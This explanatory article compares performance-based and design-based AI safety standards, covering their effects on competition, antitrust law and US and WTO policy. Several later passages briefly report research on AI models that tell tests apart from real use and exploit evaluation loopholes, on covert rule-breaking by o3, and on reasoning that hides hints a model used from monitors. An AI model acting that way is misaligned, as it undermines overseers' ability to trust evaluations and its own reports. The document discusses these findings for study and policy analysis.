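# Performance-based and design-based AI safety standards and their effects on competition

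## What are performance standards and design standards?

A safety standard is a written rule that a product, or the firm that makes it, must satisfy before other people will treat the product as safe enough. Governments write some of these rules and private organisations write many more. Ladders, car brakes and electrical wiring have had safety standards for decades, and standards for artificial intelligence (AI) models are now being developed. A performance standard sets a result or test score that the product must reach and lets the firm choose how to reach it. A design standard prescribes a technique, a material, an architecture or, in the case of AI, a training method. The choice between them affects competition as well as safety, because a firm that cannot meet a standard may lose its customers however good its product is.

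A performance standard for fire safety can require a wall to resist fire for one hour, leaving the builder free to use brick, concrete, or plasterboard on a steel frame. A design standard could instead require brick, and the builder then couldn't use a new panel even if it held back fire for two hours. The one-hour requirement refers to fire endurance, which ICC's *2012 International Building Code Handbook*, a guide to the model code behind much American building law, defines as the time for which a wall or floor confines a fire to one area, continues to perform its structural function, or both.

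For AI, a performance standard might set a maximum rate of harmful answers in a specified test, such as one per thousand requests. A design standard might require a particular type of output filter, a second program that reads the model's answer and blocks it if it looks dangerous. A developer that achieved the required rate by training the model to refuse harmful requests, without using the filter, would meet the performance standard but violate the design standard.

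Scholars of regulation and antitrust lawyers distinguish performance standards from design standards in nearly the same way. *Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead, 2004) defines a performance standard as one that specifies the outcome and lets the regulated firm choose the measures. *The Antitrust Challenge to Non-Profit Certification Organizations* (Howe and Badger, 1982) defines it as one that requires the product to achieve the desired result "without concern as to design".

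*Performance Standards vs. Design Standards* (Montgomery, McLaughlin and colleagues, 2019) draws on David Hemenway's 1980 work to divide a performance standard into a requirement, a criterion and a test. The requirement states the aim in words, such as that the model should not help anyone build a weapon. The criterion sets a numerical limit, such as one harmful answer in a thousand. The test is the method used to measure a model against that limit. For an AI model, it would have to specify which requests to send, how many times to send them and who decides whether an answer is harmful. Two standards with the same requirement and criterion can differ greatly if their tests differ.

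Even a mature test covers less than people assume. ASTM, the private standards body responsible for the usual American fire test for walls, states that the test does not measure the smoke and toxic gases the wall itself produces or how well the wall stops smoke from passing through. Nor does it simulate how the joints between walls and floors behave. A wall can therefore receive a one-hour fire rating without anyone knowing whether the people behind it could breathe during a fire.

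### The spectrum between the two

Few rules are purely performance standards or purely design standards. Coglianese and colleagues, summarising a 2002 workshop of regulators and researchers, describe the two as ends of a spectrum, with a rule's place depending on how much discretion the firm keeps. A co-author of the 2019 paper often heard a joke at the US Federal Aviation Administration that the purest performance standard is "Be safe." Nobody could enforce that, so regulators add detail, and each detail takes away some of the firm's choice. In a railway example from Coglianese and colleagues, a rule that plants beside the track must not become a fire hazard lets the railway judge what that means. A rule that plants must stay three feet from the track is easier to check but leaves less to the railway's judgment.

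A standard can therefore be written as one kind but work like the other. In *Wood v. General Motors* (1988), a federal appeals court remarked that a rule requiring drivers to be able to see in the dark is not very different from a rule requiring lights. Montgomery and colleagues reply that this shows a lack of imagination, because infrared equipment might one day let drivers see in the dark more cheaply. Both points are fair, because the rule may leave carmakers only one practical option when it takes effect, and its flexibility is useful only if someone later invents another.

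Regulators can also write performance standards that leave firms little choice in how to comply. Coglianese and colleagues note that a performance standard may apply to something as narrow as a single pump in an industrial process, which leaves the firm hardly any discretion. A regulator may also set a broad goal, such as the overall safety of a nuclear plant, but require firms to use one approved modelling method to prove they meet it. An AI standard might cap the number of harmful answers that get past the output filter. The cap is a numerical limit, as in a performance standard, but it in practice requires a filter, because a developer without one has nothing to count.

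A design standard can also be made more like a performance standard by adding an equivalence clause, which accepts any method that a firm can show works as well as the one the standard names. For example, a standard might require firms to use a particular output filter or prove that their own method blocks as much. How useful this option is depends on who judges the proof and how much the proof costs.

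Regulators often use performance and design standards together. Coglianese and colleagues cite the US rules for passenger trains, which require a type of car body that absorbs part of the impact in a crash and set how much it must absorb in crash tests. According to CMHA, a trade association for concrete masonry, a concrete block wall can get its fire rating under the International Building Code from a full-scale test, from a calculation based on hundreds of earlier tests, or from a list of familiar constructions that the code deems to comply. Builders can use the list if they prefer to follow instructions, or pay for a test if they have a new idea.

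In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and David Lazer describe a third type of rule that falls outside this spectrum. It requires firms to do their own planning and write their own internal rules, without specifying the technology or the output. A management-based rule for AI might require a developer to write a plan for finding and reducing risks, follow it, and keep records that someone can check.

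### Evaluations and safeguards

An AI performance standard needs an evaluation, which is a structured test of what an AI model can do or how it behaves. A model may know enough to help someone make a pathogen and still refuse every time. An evaluation of capability would flag this model, even though it would pass an evaluation of behaviour.

The cheapest evaluations are automated benchmarks, in which a program asks the model a fixed set of questions and scores the answers. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US government's measurement institute, recommends them for organisations short of time, expertise or money, but notes that they cannot serve every purpose. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, describes red-team testing as adversarial probing for vulnerabilities, which testers can partly automate. One automated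 form is refusal testing, which checks whether the model refuses requests it should refuse. In agentic evaluations, the model carries out long tasks with software tools. As NAAIMES points out, the design of the surrounding software and of the closed test environment also affects the results, so the score describes the whole set-up and not the model alone.

A safeguard is a measure that lowers the chance that a model causes harm, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests or filtering its output. Safeguards are the natural subject of an AI design standard, while evaluations are the natural basis of a performance standard. Developers already use safeguards and evaluations together. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because testing before release could not rule out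 that the models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons.

### Who writes AI safety standards, and how they gain force

So far, companies have written most of the rules they follow. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. These documents set out how a company plans to manage risk as its models grow more capable, and they resemble management-based rules that each firm writes for itself. Joint rules may be next. In *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), The Straits Times reported on 15 September that OpenAI had confirmed the project. About ten days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight.

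Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, describes a planned body modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that polices US brokerage firms. It would have standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors. When Stan was writing, nobody had set out what the body could do to a firm that ignored it. The comparison with FINRA is also inexact, because FINRA answers to a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. Stan reports that the AI companies had wanted federal oversight too, but a draft White House order failed to win enough support within the administration.

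Established standards bodies are a second source. These organisations write standards for an industry and often have competing firms as members. Howe and Badger put the number of private ones in the United States at more than 400 in 1982. In 2023, the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission published ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI systems. Nonprofits sometimes draft standards too. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft signed ten principles in December 2026 that had been drafted by the Ditchley Foundation, a British-American conference charity.

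Governments also write standards. In January 2026, NIST published draft voluntary practices for benchmark evaluations and noted that consistent practices were "only beginning to emerge". In September 2026, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most advanced models, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). A few jurisdictions have already turned some company practices into legal duties.

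A voluntary standard can shut a firm out of a market long before it becomes law. Customers can write the standard into their contracts. NIST expects evaluation reports to inform decisions about which AI systems to buy, and if large buyers demand a certain score, a developer without it loses those sales. Insurers can charge more or refuse cover when a firm does not comply. This practice is familiar in older industries, but the evidence for it in AI is thin. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026), a letter from a little-known group, asserts that evaluation results increasingly inform insurance underwriting. Courts add some pressure too, since a judge or jury deciding whether a firm took reasonable care may consider whether it followed the industry's standard.

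The last route is for a legislature or agency to adopt the private text, as has happened with the fire test. ASTM is a private body with no power over builders, but BIA, the American brick makers' association, notes that the International Building Code requires a fire-rated exterior wall containing foam plastic insulation to meet ASTM's test. Once a state or city enacts that code, the test becomes a legal requirement for such walls there.

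### The antitrust rules

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the central US antitrust statute since 1890, forbids contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade. Taken literally, it would outlaw most commerce. Justice Louis Brandeis, writing for the Supreme Court in *Chicago Board of Trade* (1918), reasoned that every agreement about trade restrains someone, and that the true test is whether the restraint "merely regulates and perhaps thereby promotes competition" or may suppress or even destroy it. Howe and Badger call this passage the classic statement of the law.

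Courts condemn some agreements outright, or *per se*, without considering the reasons for them. *Laws, Cases and Regulations*, a guide for standards bodies on the website ConsortiumInfo.org, puts in this category agreements to fix prices, divide up markets, limit production or boycott competitors, suppliers or customers, although the Supreme Court has narrowed the rule on boycotts.

Most other agreements fall under the rule of reason, which weighs a restraint's harm to competition against its benefits to competition. The Supreme Court set out the usual sequence in *Ohio v. American Express* (2018):

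1. The plaintiff must prove that the agreement substantially harms competition in a particular market, for example through higher prices, lower output or poorer quality. Lost sales of the plaintiff's own are not enough.
2. The defendants must then show that the agreement also benefits competition. Firms behind a safety standard might show that buyers can now compare products whose safety they could not judge for themselves.
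3. The plaintiff can still win by showing a less restrictive alternative, which is another way to get the same benefit with less harm to competition.

Some courts go on to balance the harm against the benefit if the plaintiff finds no such alternative.

The form of a standard matters most in the search for an alternative to it. A firm shut out by a design standard can propose an obvious replacement, a performance standard that its own product would pass. A firm that has failed a performance standard has a harder task, because it must find fault with the score or the test.

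Section 1 of the Sherman Act applies only to agreements, and rivals who write a standard together have clearly made one. A rule that Congress or a federal agency imposes is not an agreement among rivals, even if it excludes the same firms. Antitrust law presumes that buyers do best when competitors decide separately what to sell. A joint standard replaces some of those decisions with a common one and divides the industry into firms that comply and firms that do not. The people who vote on the standard may also work for companies that sell the technique it requires.

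Courts do not condemn this in itself. A federal appeals court wrote in 1988 that a trade association is not inherently a "walking conspiracy", and the ConsortiumInfo.org guide describes federal action against standards groups as extremely rare. Private suits are a greater concern because a winning plaintiff can collect three times the damage suffered, plus legal costs. Joint standards may also help competition. Howe and Badger, practising lawyers who were arguing for certification programmes, held that such programmes lower barriers to entry when they are based on product performance.

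The same law is now being debated in AI, mostly over whether the leading companies need an exemption from it to cooperate on safety. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request a ruse. Miller, a practising lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked a panel of contributors how the law should treat rivals who agree that safety requires releasing new capabilities more slowly. A shared safety standard is a milder kind of cooperation than a shared slowdown, but its form still matters to firms that had no part in setting it.

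### The claim and two doubts about it

Performance standards are usually thought to exclude fewer rivals than design standards, because any firm that achieves the required result may sell its product. Since 1993, US presidents have told agencies to prefer performance standards where feasible. Montgomery and colleagues, writing for the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research centre, argue that performance standards are also harder for firms to shape through lobbying. A design standard guarantees a market to whoever sells the chosen technology, which gives firms a motive to lobby for their own.

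The reasoning is sound as far as it goes, but Coglianese and colleagues found little systematic evidence for it. Several people at their workshop thought performance standards were preferable in the vast majority of cases. But when the three researchers searched the literature, asked colleagues and appealed to an international mailing list, they could not find one systematic study that compared the effects of performance standards with those of other kinds of rule.

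However, a performance standard can also exclude firms. Any firm that achieves the required result may sell its product, but it must be able to afford both the work of achieving that result and the test that proves it. If the firms that set the pass mark choose one that suits their own products, it could keep out a newcomer as surely as a rule requiring a filter would.

The other doubt is whether regulators can measure performance. Coglianese and colleagues found that performance standards work best where an inspector can observe performance directly, as with a monitor on a smokestack. Nobody can do that for rare disasters, so regulators have to rely on prediction. Much of what people fear from AI is rare and severe. A good test score may also be a poor guide to how a model will behave once it is on sale, since Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish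 a test from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations.

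## Why might a rule that names a technique shut out more rivals?

A design standard can keep a product off the market even when it is as safe as products that comply. If customers insist on a standard that requires an output filter, a developer that relies on refusal training instead can't sell to them, whatever its price or safety record. Makers of plastic electrical conduit and one kind of plywood have sued over similar exclusions.

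Many firms could adopt the required filter, so the standard does not ban them, but it costs some more than others. Montgomery and colleagues point out that an agency that picks one technology for every business probably raises costs for some firms and favours those that would have picked it anyway, whether or not the agency intends to. A firm that has used the method for three years also has engineers who know its faults, while a newcomer must hire such people or repeat their mistakes.

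Technology also keeps changing after drafters finish a standard. According to Coglianese and colleagues, performance standards can accommodate new technology and new hazards in ways that technology-based standards generally can't. Under a design standard, a firm that invents a safer method must persuade the drafters, some of whom may work for its competitors, to amend the text before it can sell the result. That makes the invention worth less, so firms have less reason to pay for research.

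A design standard can instead encourage innovation, at least for a while. In a model by Puller, the regulator cannot commit to keeping the rules unchanged after firms innovate. A monopolist then has a reason to hold back inventions, because they may bring stricter rules, while firms with competitors have a reason to invent, because a stricter rule can raise their rivals' costs. If the same holds for design standards, firms might innovate quickly to get their own method named, then slow down once the drafters have named one.

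A design standard lets anyone who holds patents on the required method charge more for it, because customers must pay or leave the market. Under a performance standard, they could use another method. *Environmental Regulation and the Eco-industry*, a theoretical paper on firms that sell pollution control, finds that the type of rule changes how strongly polluters react to the price of these services, and therefore how much power sellers have over that price.

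### How a firm profits from its rivals' costs

The standard theory comes from *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983). Its model has one dominant firm, which sets the price, and a "fringe" of small competitors that take the price as given. Each fringe firm produces until its marginal cost, the cost of one more unit, equals the price. The dominant firm serves the remaining customers. If a rule raises the fringe's marginal cost, the fringe produces less. More customers turn to the dominant firm, which can raise its price, sell more, or both.

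The rule may raise the dominant firm's costs too. Salop and Scheffman show that the firm still gains if, at its original output, the price it can charge rises by more than its own average cost. With straight-line supply and demand, that price rises by

c × s / (s + d)

where c is the increase in the fringe's marginal cost, s is the number of extra units the fringe supplies when the price rises by a dollar, and d is the number of units buyers give up when the price rises by a dollar. Suppose a safety standard adds $6 a month to the fringe's cost of serving each AI subscriber, s is 2,000 and d is 1,000. The price rises by $4, so the dominant firm profits from any standard of this kind that adds less than $4 to its own average cost. If buyers were quicker to give up their subscriptions, d would be larger and the gain smaller.

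The 1983 paper gives a mandatory product standard as one example of how a firm can raise its rivals' costs, because the standard may exclude rivals while costing the firm behind it almost nothing. The paper contrasts this with predatory pricing, in which a firm sells at a loss to drive out a competitor and hopes to recover the money later. A firm that raises its rivals' costs doesn't have to take that loss. It can profit immediately, even if every rival stays in business, and it can often make the increase hard to reverse.

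Higher costs for rivals do not always hurt buyers, however. *Cost-Raising Strategies* (Salop and Scheffman, 1986) uses a more general model in which a firm fully controls a factor that affects everyone's costs, such as a regulation. The price usually rises, but it can fall if the change makes the fringe respond more sharply to price. Total welfare can fall, but it can also rise, since sales may move from a high-cost rival to a firm that produces more cheaply. Full control is a strong assumption for a standards committee, where several competitors vote.

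In the same model, the leader and the fringe can both gain from a costly rule if nobody new can enter, because the rule can raise prices by enough to increase the fringe's profits too. Established developers of every size might then support an expensive standard together, which would hurt buyers and firms that have not yet entered. Choosing a performance standard may not prevent this. Montgomery and colleagues cite work by Peter May suggesting that performance standards are better at stopping favours to one producer than favours to a whole industry.

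### An example with two methods

Suppose an incumbent can reach a safety target by method X for $4 million, and a rival can make its model just as safe by method Y for $3 million. The rival built its model around Y, so switching to X would cost it $10 million. Before paying for safety, the rival expects to earn $8 million from the market, and the incumbent expects to earn $20 million if it is alone and $12 million if the rival enters.

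| | Performance standard: reach the target | Design standard: use X |
|---|---|---|
| Incumbent's safety cost | $4 million | $4 million |
| Rival's safety cost | $3 million | $10 million |
| Rival's decision | Enters and earns $5 million | Stays out, because it would lose $2 million |
| Incumbent's profit | $8 million | $16 million |

The incumbent spends $4 million either way, but its profit doubles if the standard names X. Getting X into the standard would therefore be worth up to $8 million in lobbying, committee work and research papers. The incumbent's engineers may sincerely believe in X, which they know best, so the committee can choose it without anyone acting in bad faith.

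The rival's $10 million is a one-off cost, whereas the formula above concerns the cost of each extra unit. Hviid and Olczak note in *Raising rivals fixed costs* that the traditional theory concentrated on variable costs, which rise with output. The difference matters in antitrust cases because a one-off cost harms buyers mainly when it keeps a firm out of the market or drives it out. If the rival expected to earn $15 million instead of $8 million, it would enter under either standard, but it would be left with $5 million instead of $12 million. Its price might not change, because the $10 million does not depend on how many customers it serves. The rival would then struggle to show the harm to competition that the rule of reason requires.

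An equivalence clause would help the rival only if proving that Y works as well as X were cheap enough. The rival expects to earn $8 million and would have to spend $3 million on Y, so it can pay up to $5 million for the proof. If the proof costs more than that, the rival stays out, even though proving Y would be cheaper than switching to X as long as the proof cost less than $7 million. Montgomery and colleagues add that such clauses leave firms with search costs and uncertainty. A rival also can't easily borrow against an approval it may not get.

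A patent on X would further strengthen the incumbent's position. Under the performance standard, the rival would pay nothing for a licence to X, because Y is cheaper. Under the design standard, a rival that expected to earn $15 million and had to spend $10 million switching to X could pay up to $5 million for the licence and still break even. The incumbent could therefore make money from the standard whether or not the rival entered.

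### Methods that an AI standard could name

A standard drafted in 2022 might have required reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model towards the ones they prefer. That would have burdened developers that could not pay many raters or that used automated feedback instead. Other methods soon followed. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) trained models to reason about written rules against deception before acting. In their tests, the rate of covert rule-breaking by OpenAI's o3 model fell from 13% to 0.4%, though they warned that some of the improvement may have occurred because the model recognised it was being tested. A standard requiring human feedback would have let developers add this training, but they would have had to keep paying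 for the older method even if they no longer needed it.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) described filters that check requests and answers for dangerous content, and reported that they added about 24% to the computing needed to run the model. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) described an arrangement that uses less computing, in which a light check screens all traffic and sends only suspicious exchanges to a heavier one. A standard that had copied the first design in 2025 would have been out of date within about a year. Because a filter runs on every request, it adds a variable cost, as in Salop and Scheffman's model, and this weighs most on firms that sell cheap, small models. Developers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, face a different problem, because a user who runs the model privately can remove the filter.

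Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and a standard could require developers to keep those steps readable to people or monitoring software. This would burden developers of models that reason through internal numbers instead of words. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) describes readable reasoning as a new but fragile opportunity for safety, since changes in training or architecture could remove it. Even readable steps can omit information that the model used. In tests reported in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton et al., 2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet was given questions containing hints and mentioned the hint in only about a quarter of the cases where it had used it.

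A rule that requires a model's reasoning to be readable is easier to defend than one that requires a particular filter, because inspectors may have no equally good way to see why a model acted. But a standard could instead require a result, such as a monitor that catches a stated share of planted misbehaviour. A developer whose model's reasoning is unreadable could then comply by finding another way to make the monitor work.

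A standard could require developers to keep a model's parameters private so that nobody can remove its safeguards. For a developer whose business depends on releasing weights, this would be close to a ban. In 2025, it would have hurt DeepSeek and Alibaba more than OpenAI. DeepSeek and Alibaba published the weights of many of their models, while OpenAI released two open-weight models that August but earned its money from closed ones.

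In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested a possible alternative to closed weights. They removed text about biological threats from a model's training data and found that the model resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training meant to teach it the missing material. However, it could still use dangerous information in the prompt, so the filtering was promising but not yet a full substitute for closed weights. A closed-weights rule would probably also age more slowly than a rule naming a particular filter, because it addresses the lasting problem that developers can't take back released models.

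### Evidence from building codes and pollution rules

In the best-known empirical study, *Regulatory Barriers to the Diffusion of Innovation*, Oster and Quigley (1977) examined why some American localities allowed four cost-saving house-building techniques while others still prohibited them. They related the differences to local conditions such as the education of the chief building official, the strength of unions and the size of building firms. This supports the claim that codes naming materials and methods can slow the spread of new ones, and that it matters who controls the code. But the study compared places that allowed a technique with places that did not, so it could not show how quickly the techniques would have spread under performance codes.

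Evidence on costs comes from Project XL, a programme in which the US Environmental Protection Agency let plants replace some technology rules with plant-specific pollution limits if they improved their environmental results. Blackman and Boyd (1999), in *Tailored Regulation*, report that half of the first eight projects gave a single cap on total emissions to each plant that had previously needed a new air permit whenever it changed its production process. The comparison with AI is fair in this respect because developers often change their models.

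One pulp plant in the programme reported saving $176,000 on permits and $200,000 on materials in the first year, and predicted savings of more than $10 million over 15 years. Setting up an agreement cost firms $325,000 on average, so the plant's first-year savings would roughly have covered it. An ordinary plant would probably save less, because firms volunteered for the programme and would do so only if they expected to gain.

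Blackman and Boyd also found that giving this freedom to only some firms can do harm. In their model of two competing firms, the one with the flexible rule has lower costs and sells more. Buyers benefit, but if that firm is the less efficient producer, it takes sales from the more efficient one and total welfare can fall. A standards body could have the same effect if it let one AI developer use an alternative method but refused its competitors.

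Broader studies suggest that regulation favours large firms, but they do not show that design standards are the reason. *How Large and Small Plants Fare under Environmental Regulation*, which used American manufacturing data from the 1970s, concluded that environmental rules had reduced the number of plants and raised their average size in industries with major clean-up problems. *Is environmental regulation bad for competition?*, a survey of the research, found that such rules can discourage new firms from entering and give established firms ways to discourage them further. Performance standards could contribute to both effects, at least through fixed testing costs.

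Federal agencies favored performance standards long before much of this evidence existed. According to Montgomery and colleagues, they already agreed on this by the time Hemenway (1980) compared the two kinds of standard in *Performance VS Design Standards*, a report for the National Bureau of Standards (now NIST). The report relied on existing literature and interviews with the bureau's staff, and illustrated its points with nine short cases. More than twenty years later, Coglianese and colleagues still could not find a systematic study of the question. The economic argument against design standards is therefore much stronger than the evidence on how many firms they have excluded.

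### When a design standard is the better choice

An inspector can check compliance with a design standard by looking for the required equipment. Checking that a developer has installed a filter takes far less work than sending a model thousands of hostile requests and judging the answers, although an installed filter may be badly configured. Under a design standard, a firm also knows what to buy before it spends the money, whereas a firm facing a performance test may spend years on a model and then fail. Montgomery and colleagues list easier analysis, monitoring and enforcement among the possible reasons why agencies still write design standards after decades of instructions to prefer performance standards.

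*Performance, Process, and Design Standards in Environmental Regulation* (Hueth and Melkonyan, 2003) models when a regulator should name a technology. In the model, a single firm chooses among several pollution-control technologies and then decides how much effort to put into using its choice. The firm knows which technology works best, while the regulator knows only one that is better than a random pick. The regulator can name that technology, pay to monitor the firm's effort, or pay to measure pollution and fine the firm when it is high. The fine can't exceed what the firm owns, even if the damage to society does.

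In this model, a performance standard is best when pollution is cheap to measure and the firm can afford a fine large enough to make it careful. A design standard is best when measurement is expensive and the regulator knows nearly as much about the technology as the firm does. Two of these conditions seem to favour design standards for AI, because dangerous behaviour is hard to measure and a serious accident could cost far more than a small developer owns. The condition about knowledge favours performance standards, because AI methods change quickly and developers usually understand their own models better than outsiders do. The limit on fines also matters less if a developer must pass a test before release, since the penalty for failing is then a lost sale. The model includes only one firm, so it can't show how either standard affects rivals.

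Besanko (1987), in *Performance versus Design Standards in the Regulation of Pollution*, models a small number of competing firms, each choosing its output based on what the others produce. Such firms tend to produce too little and charge too much even without regulation. A cap on a firm's total pollution makes this worse, because every extra unit of output forces the firm to clean up more. A rule requiring a fixed amount of equipment doesn't have this effect, so firms may produce more under it, and the benefit to buyers can outweigh the extra cost of controlling pollution in a prescribed way. The argument applies only partly to AI, because a limit of one harmful answer per thousand requests doesn't tighten as a developer gains customers, unlike a cap on the total number of harmful answers.

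Small firms may have the most to gain from clear instructions. Participants in the workshop that Coglianese and colleagues summarised noted that a performance standard can impose excessive costs on small firms, because they must search for a way to comply, and that some of these firms would rather be told exactly what to do. A five-person AI company might rather install a standard filter in a week than develop its own safety method and prove that it works. Requiring the filter helps the company only if the filter is well documented, runs with the company's model and is cheap. If a competitor owns the filter, the company may not be able to afford it.

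## Which official guidance prefers performance standards, and does it bind anyone?

Official policy generally favours performance standards, except where a design standard would work better. Congress, the White House and the members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) have all adopted this preference, but they wrote it for governments. The most detailed version is Circular A-119 (OMB, 2016), in which the White House's budget office tells federal agencies how to choose standards. These texts don't bind the companies planning a joint AI standards body, and a developer shut out by a private standard can't sue under them.

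| Text | Whom it addresses | When the preference applies | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade Agreements Act of 1979 (19 U.S.C. 2532) | US federal agencies | When appropriate | Foreign governments can complain to the US Trade Representative |
| WTO Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, Article 2.8 | Member governments | Wherever appropriate | Other member governments can bring a dispute |
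| Executive Order 12866 (1993) | US federal agencies | As far as feasible | The White House can send a draft rule back to the agency |
| Circular A-119 (2016 revision) | US federal agencies | Where feasible and appropriate | The White House can press agencies to comply |

### Trade law

A technical rule can keep out imports as effectively as a tariff, especially if it prescribes materials or methods that only domestic manufacturers use. The Trade Agreements Act therefore forbids federal agencies from using standards to create unnecessary obstacles to foreign commerce. According to OMB's summary, agencies must also treat imports no less favourably than domestic products, consider international standards, give foreign suppliers equal access to testing and certification, and, when appropriate, base standards on performance criteria instead of design criteria.

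The act is binding law, but "when appropriate" leaves most of the decision to the agency, and a private firm has no right to sue over a breach. The act doesn't bind private standards bodies. Congress only stated its "sense" that they should not create unnecessary obstacles to trade.

Article 2.8 of the WTO agreement places a similar duty on member governments to prefer performance standards when they write mandatory technical rules. If a US rule required a filter that only American companies made, a Canadian developer would have to persuade its own government to bring a case. That government might then wait years for a result, because a losing country can stall a ruling by appealing to the WTO's appeals body, which has lacked a quorum since December 2019.

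The agreement may not cover the rule, because it excludes services and government procurement, as OMB notes. A robot with a built-in AI model is a product, but a model that customers reach over the internet looks more like a service. The preference might therefore apply to a safety rule for the robot but not to the same rule for a model that controls the robot over the internet.

An annex to the agreement contains a code of good practice for private standards bodies, with the same preference for performance standards. Accepting the code is voluntary. A new AI standards body could accept it from the start, but the agreement would not require it to.

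### Instructions from the White House

President Bill Clinton's Executive Order 12866 tells agencies to specify performance objectives, as far as feasible, rather than how firms must comply. The White House enforces the order by reviewing significant draft rules. Agencies must submit these to an office within the Office of Management and Budget, which can return a draft and ask why the agency did not consider a more flexible alternative. Companies cannot enforce the order in court, but they can challenge a federal rule under ordinary administrative law, and might argue that the agency ignored an obvious alternative.

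The order originally exempted independent agencies, such as the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), from this review. President Donald Trump extended the review to them in February 2025, with an exception for monetary policy. More regulators therefore have to explain their choices to the White House, but a later president could reverse that by issuing a new order.

Circular A-119 covers a different decision, whether an agency should adopt a standard that someone else has written. OMB tells agencies to prefer performance standards but acknowledges that many standards contain both performance and design requirements. An agency choosing among mixed standards should pick the one that gives firms the most flexibility in how they reach the result.

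However, the circular puts more weight on who wrote a standard than on its form. Under a 1995 statute, agencies must use "voluntary consensus standards", which private bodies develop through an open and balanced process, unless this would be unlawful or impractical. An agency that instead uses a standard unique to government must explain why in a report to OMB. It doesn't have to file such a report when it chooses a design standard over a performance standard. OMB lists 12 considerations for judging whether a standard suits an agency's needs, including performance and whether small and medium-sized firms can comply.

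Suppose an agency wants to buy AI models, and a private body has published a consensus standard that requires an output filter. The agency could adopt that standard without explaining why it chose a design standard, but if it wrote its own performance standard instead, it would have to justify the decision to OMB. It could probably do so, because OMB's definition of "impractical" includes a standard that is inefficient or less useful than another, but the extra paperwork gives it a reason to adopt the private standard.

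Two other parts of the circular would help an excluded developer. OMB recommends that agencies consider accepting other suitable standards as alternative ways to comply, which would work like an equivalence clause. And if a consensus standard includes patented technology, the body behind it must have a policy requiring patent owners to license the technology to everyone on non-discriminatory terms, either free or for a reasonable royalty. A company that owned the required filter could then charge for it, but could not refuse to license it to a competitor.

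OMB's advice on test methods is less helpful for AI. OMB tells agencies that measurement and testing standards that are "primarily empirical in their formulation" will ordinarily need less scrutiny than standards based on less objective factors. This makes sense for measuring temperature, but in an AI evaluation the drafters decide which hostile requests to send and which answers count as harmful, and those choices can determine who passes. An agency could reasonably conclude that such a test is not primarily empirical and examine it closely.

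### How the circular affects private bodies

Private standards bodies have one legal reason to care about Circular A-119. Under the Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004, courts must apply the rule of reason to a qualifying organisation's standards work and cannot treat it as illegal *per se*. If the organisation also notifies the FTC and the Justice Department within the time allowed, a plaintiff who wins can recover only actual damages instead of triple damages.

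To qualify, the organisation's procedures must be open to interested parties, balance different interests, follow due process, include an appeals process and aim for consensus, consistent with the 1998 version of the circular. Under OMB's 2016 revision, balance means meaningful involvement from a broad range of parties, with no single interest dominating. A body controlled by three large AI developers would probably fail that test unless it gave real influence to smaller developers, customers and outside researchers.

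The statute protects organisations that use a fair process, whatever kind of standard they set. A qualifying organisation that requires a particular filter receives the same protection as one that sets a maximum rate of harmful answers. The protection doesn't cover the companies that take part, so an excluded developer could still seek triple damages from the competitors on the committee.

### The FTC's proposed rule of 1978

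On 7 December 1978, the FTC proposed a rule to regulate private standards bodies directly (reprinted in Rawie, 1980, *Economics of the Product Certification Industry*). The rule would have required these bodies to announce their work, let anyone participate, and respond to complaints about their standards. A violation would have counted as an unfair method of competition under the FTC's statute.

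The investigation behind it grew out of a case about plastic foam insulation that the FTC provisionally settled in 1974. The sellers had allegedly relied on small-scale ASTM tests that did not accurately predict the fire hazard in actual use. The FTC then told its staff to investigate ASTM and other organisations whose standards might be deceptive or unfair.

The staff's list of complaints included a "tendency to use narrow design standards rather than performance standards", high costs and complex procedures that favoured established firms, delays in updating standards, and a tendency to use pass-fail standards instead of graded ones. The last complaint applies to many performance standards, since a product that barely passes gets the same result as one that does far better.

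These were allegations, and the FTC said it had not adopted any of its staff's findings. Rawie, an economist at the National Bureau of Standards, noted that the staff's conclusions about certification appeared to rest on about twenty incidents rather than industry-wide data. Underwriters Laboratories, a leading product tester, and an association of appliance manufacturers disputed the staff's account of specific incidents. Rawie thought it was hard to tell which criticisms were justified.

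The proposed rule did not ban design standards. Section 457.6 instead gave people five grounds for challenging any standard:

1. The standard raises prices or excludes products and lacks a factual basis.
2. It excludes a product that is at least equivalent, in actual use, to one that it allows.
3. It excludes a product that is inferior in actual use, although a less restrictive alternative exists.
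4. It harms a superior product by leading reasonable buyers to assume that the product is no better than others that comply.
5. It misrepresents a product's qualities in a way that would affect reasonable buyers' decisions.

A standards body would normally have had 60 days to start correcting the problem or explain why it refused. A dissatisfied complainant could then have appealed to an independent board, but the standards body would only have had to "act reasonably" in deciding how far to follow the board's decision.

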